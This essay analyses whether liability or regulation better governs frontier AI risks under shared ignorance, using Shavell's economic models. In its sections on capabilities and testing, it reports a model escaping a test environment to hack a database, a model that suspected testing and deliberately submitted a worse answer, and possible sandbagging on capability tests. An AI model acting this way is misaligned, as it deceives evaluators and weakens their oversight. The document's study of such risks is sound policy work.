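# Choosing between liability and regulation when no one knows the hazards of frontier AI

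## Liability, regulation and the usual assumption about who knows the risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. People outside those companies bear part of the risk. A model might empty a stranger's bank account, for example, or help someone build a weapon. Economists call this a negative externality, a cost that one party's choice imposes on others. A company that bears only part of the cost of its choices tends to spend too little on safety.

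The law has two main ways of correcting this. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. Ex ante regulation sets rules for conduct before any harm occurs, and the rules apply whatever the outcome. In the United States, liability for accidents comes mostly from tort law, the largely judge-made law under which injured people sue for compensation. It already applies to AI developers without any new statute. When economists compare the two methods, the result depends heavily on who knows the risk. They usually assume that the company creating a risk understands it better than a public authority does, which favours liability. That assumption is in doubt for frontier AI, because developers often do not know what their own models can do or how they might cause harm.

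### One accident under liability and under regulation

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical accident. A company releases a powerful general-purpose model, and some months later a user tells it to make money. The model does so by hacking into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted. This scenario has since become more plausible. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that in July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's online database.

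To see how the law changes what the developer does, suppose the theft would total $100 million. By spending $2 million on tests and safeguards before release, the developer could cut the chance of the theft from 5 percent to 1 percent.

Strict liability means that the developer pays for harm it causes, however careful it was. Its expected bill is $5 million if it skips the tests (5 percent of $100 million) and $1 million if it runs them. The tests cost $2 million and reduce that bill by $4 million, so the developer runs them without an official having to order it to.

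Under negligence, the developer pays only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. If a court would treat the tests as reasonable care, a developer that runs them owes nothing even if the theft happens, while one that skips them still faces an expected bill of $5 million. The developer therefore runs the tests under this rule too. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, describes the general result that both rules lead to the same level of care when courts make no mistakes.

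Strict liability requires a court to measure only the harm, while negligence also requires it to work out which precautions were worth taking and which ones the developer took. In practice, courts rely on statutes, industry custom and expert witnesses to answer these questions. Nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for a company that trains frontier models.

Strict liability and negligence can also lead to different decisions about whether to release the model. After the tests, a 1 percent chance of theft remains, which amounts to $1 million in expected harm. Under strict liability the developer bears that expected harm, so the release costs it $3 million in total. Under negligence the victims bear it, so the release costs the developer $2 million. If the release would earn $2.5 million, the developer would go ahead under negligence but not under strict liability. Not releasing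 the model is right only if those earnings are the whole benefit. AI models may well do good that their developers aren't paid for, which is why van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability could hold back useful work.

For now, negligence is the only form of liability that clearly applies to American AI developers. Courts reserve strict liability mainly for a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and they are slow to add to it. Some states may come to treat AI models as products, in which case product liability law, which mixes strict and fault-based rules, would also apply.

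Under regulation, an agency orders the developer to run the $2 million of tests. The developer faces a penalty for skipping them even if no theft or other harm ever happens. Its reasons for taking care no longer depend on a victim noticing the loss, finding the culprit and winning in court. But the agency now has to know that the tests are worth $2 million.

### Standards, licences and duties to test or report

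How much the agency has to know depends on the kind of regulation. A fixed standard specifies the precaution. It might, for example, require a developer to run certain tests before giving a model access to payment systems. Whoever writes the standard has to know in advance which precautions work. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, grants that such rules are good at spreading well-established safety practices, but thinks they are poor at getting companies to look for new ones.

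Under licensing, the developer chooses the precautions but may not begin the activity until an authority gives permission. The US Food and Drug Administration approves new medicines this way. The authority does not need to know how to make the product safe, but it must be able to tell an acceptable risk from an unacceptable one. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, doubts that any authority can do that for AI while experts disagree so widely about the dangers.

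Duties to test or report require less knowledge from the regulator, because the rule need not define in advance what counts as safe. The developer must test its model for dangerous abilities and tell the regulator what it finds, or report what has gone wrong. If the bank-hacking model had tried to guess passwords during testing, the developer would have had to tell the regulator before release. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and to report incidents.

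These differences matter for the dispute over AI because much of the case against "regulation" is really against fixed standards. An agency that knows too little to write a good standard may still be able to use a report.

### Shavell's four determinants

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Shavell (1984) named four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: differences in knowledge between private parties and the regulator, the chance that a party could not pay in full for the harm, the chance that it would not be sued, and administrative costs.

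Developers usually know their own risks better than an agency does, which favours liability. Under liability the developer decides how much to spend on precautions, and under a fixed standard the agency decides. A second developer, whose model has no access to the internet and almost no chance of stealing anything, would know that the $2 million of tests would be a waste for it. An agency that cannot tell the two developers apart must order the tests from both or from neither. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, derives the same result for a whole industry. A uniform standard makes low-risk firms do too much and lets high-risk firms do too little, whereas under liability each firm fits its spending to its own risk. Where the authority has better information than the firms, the same reasoning favours regulation.

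Liability gives a developer less reason to take precautions when it cannot pay for the harm it may cause. Suppose the first developer has assets of only $30 million. It cannot lose more than that, so its expected damages are $1.5 million without the tests and $300,000 with them. The tests cost $2 million but now save it only $1.2 million, so it skips them. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages for a harm it may cause. Large AI companies have far more than $30 million, but some of the harms people fear from frontier models would exceed the assets of any company. An order to run the tests binds a poor company as much as a rich one, if the agency can enforce it.

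A company that expects to escape lawsuits behaves in much the same way. If the developer has ample assets but victims sue over only a quarter of the losses, the tests would save it $1 million instead of $4 million, and it again skips them. Escaping lawsuits is quite likely with software. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, a person whose bank login has been stolen may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. People also tend not to sue over harm that is spread thinly over many people or has no clear price, such as interference in an election.

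In both examples, the developer knows its risk and neglects it anyway. Better information would not help, so these two factors favor regulation even when the developer knows more about the risk than anyone else.

Liability is often cheaper to administer than regulation when accidents are rare, because lawsuits cost money only after harm has happened, while inspectors must be paid every year. Shavell notes that liability can lose this advantage when a harm is hard to trace, or when pollution continuously injures millions of people who would each have to prove a loss. It is hard to say which method would cost less for frontier AI, because there are few developers to inspect, but both inspections and trials would require scarce technical skill.

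Shavell concluded from the four factors together that society is broadly right to leave ordinary accidents mainly to liability and to regulate serious hazards to health and the environment directly. His formal model, in which firms differ in the harm they might do, also shows that using both is generally better than using either alone. A legal minimum makes firms take precautions when liability fails to motivate them, and liability leads riskier firms to do more than the minimum.

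For the gravest harms from frontier AI, there are two reasons to favour regulation over liability: developers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause, and they may never be successfully sued. Anyone who proposes liability as the main instrument therefore has to fix both problems, and much of the remaining case for liability depends on the claim that developers know the risks better than regulators do.

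### What the laboratories know

Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, published two of the positions in this dispute in 2024. In May, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung gave tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary" role. It could fill the gap until Congress or the states regulate, and support the rules afterwards, but if they had to choose one, they would probably choose regulation. Their reasons included the difficulty of proving what caused a harm, the limits of a company's assets, and the years that courts take to reach a judgment. They did see one advantage in tort law. Regulators will probably know much less than the companies and would have to keep their rules ahead of the technology, while a court judges a case after the harm has happened.

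In his reply in August, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed relying mainly on liability. He argues that developers impose risks they do not pay for, and that liability would make them pay. He wants strict liability because negligence law would require only safety practices that are already well established. Since no company could pay for the largest catastrophes, he proposes extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. He also makes the standard argument that the laboratories training frontier AI are better placed than agencies to understand it. A year later, Weil added that disagreement about the dangers strengthens the case for liability, because the law can work without anyone settling that disagreement first. Each company acts on its own expertise and pays if it turns out to be wrong.

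Yet Weil also writes in the 2024 reply that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, and that no rules short of a global ban above some level of capability would ensure safety. He means this as a point against regulators, who cannot require a precaution that no one has discovered, but it is a problem for liability too. In the bank example, the developer ran the tests because it could compare 5 percent with 1 percent. Without those figures, a company facing the threat of a lawsuit still has a reason to care about the risk, but it does not know how large the risk is or whether $2 million of tests would reduce it. Weil answers that a company that expects to pay damages will find out both.

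Laboratories can know more than agencies and still know too little. Ramakrishnan describes an enormous gap in expertise between frontier developers and nearly everyone else, including academic experts, but he also says that some of the most severe risks, such as models that evade human control, are "not yet well understood". When both sides know little, the laboratories' advantage supports the case for liability much less than it did in the bank example, where the better-informed party knew enough to choose well. Even in the version of Shavell's model where firms are partly ignorant, the regulator has the information they lack.

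Writers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same lack of knowledge. In September 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the Wall Street Journal for building on tort law, partly because he thought AI safety was too poorly understood for detailed regulation. By 2026 he thought it was still poorly understood, but dangerous capabilities had begun to appear, and he now holds that rules are urgently needed before harm occurs. One of his reasons is that fear of lawsuits can discourage a company from investigating its own models, which is nearly the opposite of what Weil predicts. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that if tort law leads, judges and juries with no particular expertise are likely to write the first real standards.

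If the laboratories do not know the risk either, the choice between liability and regulation depends largely on what kind of knowledge they lack. A developer that has thought of the bank theft but cannot say how likely it is is in a different position from one that has never thought of it.

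## What it means for an AI hazard to be unknown to everyone

Shared ignorance means that developers, regulators, courts, insurers and possible victims all lack the relevant knowledge of a hazard. It takes several forms, some easier to remedy than others. Outsiders can easily assume that ignorance is shared when it isn't, because a developer can test models they have never seen and may keep the results to itself.

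### Four states of knowledge

A risk has known odds when people can list the possible outcomes and have good evidence of how likely each one is. Some risks from frontier AI are of this kind. OpenAI tested its Astra model with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, that asked for forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests, so OpenAI could expect about 85 of every 1,000 similar requests to get through. The estimate holds only for requests like those in the tests, and attackers can invent new kinds.

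Under Knightian uncertainty, which the economist Frank Knight described in 1921, people can list the possible outcomes but have no well-founded probabilities for them. One example is the possibility that terrorists will build a biological weapon with a model's help. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts harms like this with the side effects of medicines. Doctors know what liver damage looks like, and researchers can count how many patients in a drug trial develop it, but nobody can count AI-assisted biological attacks this way. Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, had teams play terrorists planning such an attack and reported in 2024 that access to a language model made little difference. That result applies to those teams and the models of the time, and nobody can derive from it the odds that some group will one day succeed. A developer facing such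 a hazard needs a decision rule that does not depend on odds.

Unawareness means that nobody has thought of the harm at all. It is close to what John Kay and Mervyn King call radical uncertainty, in which people cannot even conceive of all the relevant events. A current example is impossible to give, since naming the harm would end the unawareness, but there are past ones. Someone listing the dangers of language models in 2019 would probably have thought of fake news. They would probably have missed prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and a model that reads the text obeys them. Anthropic now tests for it, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview includes several such tests. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports what it found out about a new model.)

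Carpenter and colleagues propose reducing unawareness by having teams write detailed catastrophe scenarios, for which insurers would then estimate the losses and the odds. The US government's terrorism insurance programme already does part of this. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta, an attack that has never happened. Describing a harm makes people aware of it, but usually still leaves them with Knightian uncertainty, because insurers have little evidence for any probability they assign to a new kind of disaster.

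A hazard may be knowable even though nobody has looked for it yet. In early November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, did not yet know whether OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a well-defended company network. It tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November and found that the model could. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute had needed five months to build the simulated network, but the median successful attack cost only $168 in model usage.

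Before such a test, the situation looks like Knightian uncertainty because nobody knows the odds, but someone can learn them by spending time and money. A legal duty to test is therefore useful against hazards that nobody has looked for. It does much less against unawareness, since a tester who has not thought of a harm can find it only by accident.

### Capability, route and precaution

In the bank example, the 5 percent chance of theft depended on whether the model could hack into accounts and how likely a user's request was to make it do so. The fall to 1 percent depended on whether the tests and safeguards would work. A developer can be ignorant of the capability, of how it could lead to harm, or of the precaution, and may know one without knowing the others. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) draws part of this distinction by separating the problem of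 unexpected capabilities from the problem of keeping a released model from doing harm.

In AISI's test, the doubt was whether the model was skilled enough to carry out a break-in. Everyone already understood how a break-in hurts a company. With biological weapons, it is often harder to tell how a capability would lead to harm than to measure the capability. A developer can measure how well a model answers questions about viruses without knowing whether good answers would enable an amateur to build a weapon, because the amateur would also need materials and laboratory skill.

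When Anthropic finished Mythos Preview, it knew that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and that attackers could use this ability. But it did not yet have safeguards that would make a general release acceptable, so it gave the model only to selected organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work. A developer can withhold a model when it has no more precise precaution, but doing so gives up many of the benefits along with the risk.

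### Skills that developers found by testing

Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits (code that uses a flaw in software to break in) is also one of the better examples of a capability that a developer discovered after training. The news site Claw Times reports a test on the Firefox browser in which Anthropic's previous model produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The research group Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks as an outside check and also called the model a major advance in writing exploits.

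Anthropic wrote that it "did not explicitly train" the model to have these skills, which came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees the same pattern across the industry. If that is right, developers have to test for dangerous skills, because leaving a skill out of the training does not rule it out.

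Anthropic had a general warning, because early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour safety review before letting its staff use a model widely. The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only later, when staff were using the model under monitoring, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

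When Anthropic decided to let its staff use the model, it did not know some important facts, but it learned them sooner than others did. Staff had access from 24 February, and Anthropic published its findings on 7 April. For part of those six weeks, the company and the outside testers it had chosen knew much more about the hazard than any court or insurer could.

AISI was also surprised by how quickly models improved. In April it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra, the next model AISI tested, succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded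 in all 12 of its own. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the network to hold for much longer. The models had their safeguards switched off and the network contained a misconfiguration, so the result probably overstates what a member of the public could do with them.

Part of the surprise may come from the way the test works. An attack on a network is a chain of steps, and one failure can stop it. If a model gets only one try at each of 30 steps and succeeds at each 90 percent of the time, it completes the attack about 4 percent of the time. With a 99 percent success rate at each step, it completes the attack about 74 percent of the time. A fairly steady improvement in skill can turn near-certain failure into likely success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found large but less abrupt gains between the same two models on a different set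 of tests. Success rose from 14 to 63 percent on the easy challenges and from 17 to 39 percent on the hard ones, and neither model solved any in the top category.

Better measurement might not end the surprises, since AISI was already measuring the trend in AI hacking ability and still underestimated it. AISI estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and newer models then did better than it had projected, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports.

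In August 2026, before AISI's December results, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. One way to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI had an informational advantage because only it could run the model, but it could not yet tell whether the model had reached that level.

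### Models that suspect a test

Test results can mislead if a model behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested. The blog monkfrom.earth, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that in about 29 percent of one set of transcripts, Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility that it was being tested. In another case, the model found a way to cheat on a task, then submitted a less accurate answer because a near-perfect one would look suspicious.

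A reassuring test result may show only that a model behaves well when it detects that it is being tested. A model could also do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous skills, which would lead testers to underestimate the hazard. Both problems limit what anyone, including the developer, can learn from testing.

These problems are worse for outsiders. Anthropic could look for unspoken suspicion in the model's internal activity, but someone who only exchanges messages with the model cannot. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, faced a similar limit when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. An outside evaluator runs its own tests but relies partly on the developer's statements to interpret the results.

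### What METR saw inside Anthropic

In 2026 METR got a much closer look at a developer's private evidence when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. That speedup affects how much time anyone will have to study one model before a stronger one arrives. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, over eleven weeks, METR staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

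Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. Internal scores for unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain. A regulator relying on public information could therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion, even though the figures were accurate.

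Anthropic had also been more definite in public than in private. Its public risk report of August 2026 said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version the company's central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

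A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets it when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

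METR could challenge the August report in this way because Anthropic had let it see the private version. METR had less information for its earlier reviews. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and too loosely worded to show much about the risk. That report also relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal report and called it relatively lightweight.

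The public still cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. The concern is reasonable because faster progress was the hazard under study, but the redactions leave courts and insurers to trust METR's result.

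Yet all this access did not settle the question. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Its estimate from test scores alone ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up, while Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about the share. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

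### Which parts of the ignorance are shared

Once a model exists, its developer knows much about what it can do that outsiders don't, because the developer has the test scores, the logs of internal use and the model itself, often weeks or months before anyone else. METR obtained some of this from Anthropic by agreement, and a regulator with the right powers could demand it. Before training, developers are much closer to outsiders in how little they know. They can expect the next model to be stronger, but neither they nor AISI have been able to forecast particular skills reliably.

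Developers have less of an advantage in knowing how harm could happen. People who defend networks may well know more about how break-ins succeed than people who train models. AISI built Zero Energy with a security firm, SpecterOps, and had Britain's National Cyber Security Centre review the design. Banks know how thieves move money, and biologists know which steps in making a weapon are difficult. Because each group has only part of the knowledge, a hazard can go unrecognised even when the groups together know enough to recognise it.

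Ignorance about which precautions work is most widely shared where the potential harm is greatest. OpenAI knows how often Astra refuses a forbidden request, but that figure is of little use in working out how to control a much more capable system. Anthropic writes in the Mythos Preview system card that, without further progress, its current methods could easily fail to prevent catastrophic actions by significantly more advanced models. A regulator could obtain every file the company has and still not learn which methods would be good enough.

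## How shared ignorance changes the economic comparison

Shavell's formal model can show how much of the case for liability depends on the developer's better knowledge. This requires removing that knowledge from the developer without giving it to anyone else.

### Shavell's model

A party spends x dollars on care, meaning precautions of any kind. The probability that it causes an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. An accident does h dollars of harm. Parties differ in how much harm they would do, and each party knows its own h. The regulator knows only how h varies across the whole group. Society wants to keep the sum of care and expected harm as low as possible:

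x + p(x)·h

A party takes the right amount of care when spending one more dollar on it would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm. More dangerous parties should therefore spend more.

Under liability, a party that does harm may pay less than h. Victims sue with probability q, and the party cannot pay more than its assets, y. It therefore minimises

x + p(x)·q·min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If victims always sue and the party can always pay, this is the same sum as society's, and the party takes the right amount of care. Otherwise it behaves as if its accidents did less harm than they do. Even then, its care rises with h until h reaches y, so liability still makes use of what the party knows.

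The regulator's best uniform standard is the care that would be right for a party with average h.

In Shavell's numerical example, the chance of an accident, p(x), is e^(−0.1x) when a party spends x dollars on care, so every extra $10 of care cuts that chance by about 63 percent. Harm is equally likely to be any multiple of $1,000 from $10,000 to $100,000. The right amount of care is $69.08 for the least dangerous party and $92.10 for the most dangerous. The best single standard is $86.12, which is the right amount for a party that would do $55,000 of harm.

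Shavell finds that liability does better than this standard when parties have assets of $80,000 and victims sue 90 percent of the time, but worse when assets are $60,000 and victims sue half the time. By his formulas, spending on care plus expected harm averages $96.12 per party under the standard, about $94.70 under liability in the first case, and about $99.40 under liability in the second. A regulator who knew every party's h could bring the average down to about $94.60, so liability comes very close to the ideal in the first case. In the second case, a party that would do $100,000 of harm expects to pay only $30,000 for an accident, so it spends $80.06 on care when it should spend $92.10.

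Using both liability and regulation allows the regulator to set a lower standard. With assets of $80,000 and a 90 percent chance of suit, the best standard falls from $86.12 to $70. The lower standard affects only parties that would do less than about $13,000 of harm, because the rest already spend more than $70 to reduce the damages they expect to pay. With assets of $60,000 and a 50 percent chance of suit, the threat of damages never leads any party to spend as much as $86.12. The best standard therefore stays at $86.12, and adding liability achieves nothing. Shavell's general result in favour of using both applies only where liability is weakened but still strong enough to make some parties spend more than the standard requires.

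### A danger that only the regulator understands

Shavell then supposes that the regulator also knows something about the harm. He splits the harm into two parts, h = h1 + h2. Each party knows its own h1, which depends on its circumstances. Only the regulator knows h2, which is the same for every party. Shavell argues that the regulator may not be able to simply announce h2, because such information can be too complex or technical to pass on easily. He considers this plausible for many health and environmental risks, where judging the danger may take medical or ecological expertise.

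A liable party must now act on its own h1 and its average guess at h2. If the true h2 is much higher than that guess, the party takes too little care, and regulation can do better than liability even when victims always sue and parties can always pay. If the true h2 is lower, the party takes more care than it would if it knew h2, which partly offsets the effect of the damages it expects to escape.

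In the numerical version, h1 lies between $0 and $90,000, and h2 is equally likely to be $0, $10,000 or $20,000. A regulator acting alone would set a standard of $84.12, $86.12 or $87.80, depending on which value of h2 it knew to be true. With assets of $80,000 and a 90 percent chance of suit, liability alone does better than these standards, because differences in h1 matter more here than the regulator's knowledge of h2. Combining liability and regulation does better still if h2 is $10,000 or $20,000, with standards of $70 and $81 respectively. If h2 is zero, it is best to set no standard, since the parties are already more careful than they need to be.

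### When nobody knows h2

For frontier AI, it is often more realistic to suppose that neither side knows h2. Suppose first that everyone at least agrees on the odds of each possible value, that victims always sue, and that parties can pay in full. Writing E for an average, a liable party minimises

x + p(x)·(h1 + E[h2])

and the regulator minimises

s + p(s)·(E[h1] + E[h2])

where s is the standard. The unknown part enters both sums in the same way, as its average. The only difference is that the party uses its own h1 while the regulator has to use the average one. If h1 is the same for everybody, the liable party and the regulator choose exactly the same level of care. Shared ignorance by itself therefore favours neither method, and liability keeps only the advantage it gets from h1.

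The same reasoning applies when nobody knows whether precautions work. If everyone is unsure how quickly p(x) falls but agrees on the odds of each possibility, both sides again have to use the average.

The result changes when the liable party has limited assets. If it can pay at most y, liability gives it no reason to care how far the harm might exceed y, and a poorly understood hazard may cause far more harm than that.

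These illustrative figures use the accident probability from Shavell's example. Let h1 be $45,000 for every party. Let h2 be $10 million with a probability of 1 percent and zero otherwise, for an average of $100,000. Nobody knows which value h2 takes. Each party has assets of $60,000, and victims always sue.

The regulator works with an average harm of $145,000 and requires $95.82 of care, which gives an expected social cost (care plus expected harm) of about $105.80. A liable party that has an accident faces a 99 percent chance of owing $45,000 and a 1 percent chance of losing its $60,000 and going bankrupt. Its expected payment is only $45,150, so it spends $84.15 on care. The chance of an accident is then about 1 in 4,500, compared with 1 in 14,500 under the regulator's standard, and the expected social cost rises to about $116.30. Adding liability to the standard would change nothing,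 because the threat of damages never leads a party to spend more than $84.15.

With unlimited assets, the party would count the whole $10 million and choose $95.82, just as the regulator does. So the regulator does better in this illustration even though it knows nothing that the party doesn't.

Under liability, a company may spend too little on precautions even if it could easily pay for the average accident. A company with $200,000 in assets could pay in full if an accident were certain to cause $145,000 in harm, and it would spend the right amount on precautions, $95.82. If an accident instead had a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 million loss, the company would spend only $84.46, although the average harm is the same. Comparing a developer's assets with the harm it will probably do is therefore a poor guide to how well liability will work. This example doesn't show how often frontier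 developers would be unable to pay, which depends on the size of the harm and on insurance.

### How much the developer's better knowledge is worth

Defenders of liability can reply that the developer only needs to know more than the agency, even if it knows little. Relative knowledge is the first of Shavell's determinants, and a developer knows its own h1 better than outsiders do. The model supports this reply, because a party that can pay in full makes better use of h1 than the regulator can, however large h2 is.

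But the advantage may be small. In the first example, where h ran from $10,000 to $100,000, liability beats the single standard by about $1.50 per party if victims always sue and parties always pay. Adding an unknown h2 that averages $100,000 for everyone shrinks the gap to about 15 cents. The most dangerous party is then less than twice as dangerous as the least dangerous one, rather than ten times, so one standard suits both fairly well. A small weakness in liability, such as victims who sometimes fail to sue, could easily outweigh that advantage.

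This depends on Shavell's assumption that the two parts of the harm add. If the unknown part multiplies the known part, the gap stays at $1.50 however large the unknown part is. Suppose nobody knows how much damage a hijacked AI assistant does to its user, but each developer knows how many users it has. Knowing the number of users remains just as valuable, because a developer with ten times as many users still poses ten times the danger. A model that escapes its developer's control is probably closer to the additive case, since the damage it could do may have little to do with the number of customers.

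Shavell's paper contains another argument for liability, which does not require the developer to know more than the agency. He compares liability with a tax on pollution. An authority must set the tax before the damage happens and may get the amount wrong, whereas a court sets damages afterwards, when it can see the harm. If the $10 million loss happens, the court can order the developer to pay $10 million even though nobody expected the loss.

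This is an advantage when no one knows the hazards, but it helps the state much more than the developer. The developer must still decide how much to spend before release, with estimates no better than the agency's, and it will never pay more in damages than it owns. The advantage also belongs mainly to strict liability, since a court applying negligence must estimate how likely the harm was as well as how large it was.

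### When there are no agreed odds

Everyone in the illustration agreed that the $10 million loss had a 1 percent chance of happening. Under Knightian uncertainty, nobody has good grounds for that figure, and the regulator's standard is very sensitive to it. The best standard would be $86.12 if the chance were 0.1 percent and $115.57 if it were 10 percent. Over the same range, a party with assets of $60,000 would barely change its spending, from $84.12 to $84.45.

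Shared ignorance makes the comparison between liability and regulation less one-sided. If the regulator requires $95.82 of care and the right figure turns out to be 0.1 percent, the expected social cost is about $99.60, against $96.30 under liability. Liability does better in this case because the party's limited assets happen to keep it from spending too much on an exaggerated danger. If the right figure is 10 percent, both methods produce too little care, but liability is much worse, with an expected social cost of about $316 against $168 under regulation.

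Several economists have adapted the accident model for people who do not trust any single probability. They compare strict liability with negligence and leave out regulation. Their work is still relevant to the choice between liability and regulation, because a negligence standard and a regulatory standard both specify how much care a party should take.

The first was Teitelbaum's *A Unilateral Accident Model Under Ambiguity* (2007). In his model, the injurer has a best guess at the odds of an accident but isn't fully confident in it. An optimistic injurer gives extra weight to the best outcome, and a pessimistic one to the worst. Teitelbaum finds that as confidence falls, optimists generally take less care and pessimists take more. Neither strict liability nor negligence is generally efficient under this ambiguity, but he finds that negligence is more robust to it.

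Chakravarty and Kelsey (2017), in *Ambiguity and Accident Law*, reach a similar conclusion for accidents that the victim can also help to prevent. They write the injurer's view of a choice as a weighted average:

δ·(1−α)·best outcome + δ·α·worst outcome + (1−δ)·expected outcome

Here δ measures how little the injurer trusts its best guess, and α measures how pessimistic the injurer is. The expected outcome is calculated from the best guess.

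In the paper's worked example, taking x units of care costs x², the harm from an accident is 1 minus the combined care of both sides, and the right amount of care for the injurer is half the probability of an accident. Suppose that probability is 10 percent, which makes the right amount 0.05, and the injurer trusts the figure only halfway (δ = 0.5). Under strict liability, a complete pessimist would choose 0.275, more than five times the right amount, and a complete optimist would choose 0.025, half the right amount.

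Under negligence, the court sets the standard at 0.05, and both the pessimist and the optimist meet it. Complying fully protects the pessimist from an uncertain bill. The optimist would save very little by falling short and would then have to pay for any accident. For a probability of 25 percent, Chakravarty and Kelsey calculate that even a complete optimist complies unless δ is above about 0.94. The injurer only has to decide whether to comply, and even someone who badly misjudges the odds will usually decide correctly.

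Developers' optimism is a practical concern. Most people in experiments avoid unknown odds, but Chakravarty and Kelsey note that people are most likely to prefer them when the choice involves losses or very unlikely events. Accidents usually involve both. A developer that would have to pay for a rare catastrophe might therefore be tempted to assume it won't happen.

But the court in this model knows the odds. Chakravarty and Kelsey suggest that it might have learned them from similar past accidents, and they acknowledge a case for letting the court face ambiguity too. A court dealing with a new hazard from a frontier model would have few or no similar accidents to learn from, and negligence does not protect against the court's errors of judgment as it does against the developer's. If the court believed that the probability was 2 percent when it was really 10, it would set the standard at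 0.01, and the developer would comply with that as readily as with the correct standard.

The argument also doesn't depend on a court setting the standard. An agency's rule would hold the optimist and the pessimist to the same level of care, and it would apply before anyone was hurt. These models mainly support a fixed standard over leaving each developer to its own judgment, which is at least as good an argument for regulation as for negligence. Regulation and negligence both require someone who knows roughly what the standard should be.

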